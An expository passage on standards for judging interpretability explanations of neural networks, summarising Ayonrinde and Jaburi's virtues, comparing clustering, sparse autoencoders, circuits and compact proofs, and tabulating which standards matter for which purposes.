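A **fruitful** explanation predicts things that nobody knew when it was proposed, as general relativity predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight. An explanation of a network can also be fruitful by helping with a further task, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model. This standard guards against explanations that merely fit old data, but a network trained to imitate another can also predict the other's new outputs without explaining them.

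Finally, an explanation is better if it appeals to **general laws** or principles, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not require an explanation to be a deduction. They worry that researchers who only list features will be like biologists who name every beetle without learning how beetles evolved. The worry is fair, but a law alone may not show how something happens, as in Dray's example of the seized engine.

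They also value explanations that account for several facts together. Suppose one explanation implies that a model has an even chance of passing each of two tests, independently. Another implies that the same circuit handles both tests, so the model will either pass both or fail both, with equal probability. If the model passes both, that result had a probability of 1/4 under the first explanation and 1/2 under the second, although both explanations imply the same probability of passing each test separately.

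Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these virtues to compare methods:

- *Clustering*, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats each group alike, can be simple and easy to test. But it does not describe causes.
- Sparse autoencoders do better, because the same features have to account for many activations. However, some features hardly affect the output, and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason.
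- Circuits describe causes, and interventions can show that a proposed circuit is wrong. Their weakness is that researchers usually study one at a time and rarely find principles that connect them.
- Compact proofs take account of the most virtues, although they do not yet work well for much larger models.

None of these methods gets the top rating for appealing to laws. Compact proofs get a middling one, and the others get the lowest.

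The comparison is useful as a list of what each method neglects. It is less useful for choosing between two explanations, because there is no formula for weighing one virtue against another. That weighing matters when judging the record of a forward pass, for example. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's assessment, the record is accurate, precise, consistent, testable and causal, yet it isn't a good explanation because it is so complicated and we learn nothing from it about other inputs.

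### How precise does an explanation have to be?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right standard depends on what we want to do with the explanation. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its safety requires a much more exact one. An explanation can also be too precise, since one that covered every small fluctuation would include a lot of noise.

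They add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. Suppose one explanation's predictions are off by 1 point on every input, while a second explanation's predictions are exactly right on 99 inputs out of 100 and off by 50 points on the remaining one. The second has the smaller average error, 0.5 points instead of 1, but its worst error is 50 times as large. The second is better for forecasting a model's typical performance, and the first is better for ruling out disasters.

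An explanation's purpose determines which of its features have to be accurate, but not whether they are accurate, so explanatory faithfulness isn't a matter of taste. A railway map that gets all the distances wrong can still be good for planning a journey, though it would be useless to a surveyor. If the map shows two stations in the wrong order, it is incorrect whether or not a passenger cares about the order.

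Purpose also affects how much it matters that several explanations pass the same tests. If we only want to predict outputs, we can use any of them. If we want to repair a network, two explanations that locate a variable in different neurons may recommend different changes, so we need to find out whether both changes would work. Matching the standards to some common purposes gives:

| Purpose | Standards that matter most | What the explanation can do without |
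|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs on familiar kinds of input | Behavioural faithfulness on inputs that researchers did not use to find the explanation | Correct intermediate steps |
| Predicting outputs on unfamiliar kinds of input | Fruitfulness, and explanatory faithfulness as a reason to expect that the agreement will continue | A perfect fit to every known output |
| Repairing or steering a network | Causal abstraction for the variable that somebody will change; completeness, in case a backup undoes the change | An account of unrelated parts |
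| Assurance that a network will not fail badly | The worst error over all permitted inputs, with a proof if possible | Being easy for people to follow |
| Understanding how one network does a task | Explanatory faithfulness, and causal abstraction with a simple translation that fails on random networks; simplicity | Exact prediction of every output |
| Understanding what networks have in common | Accounting for many facts together; general laws | The details of any one network |
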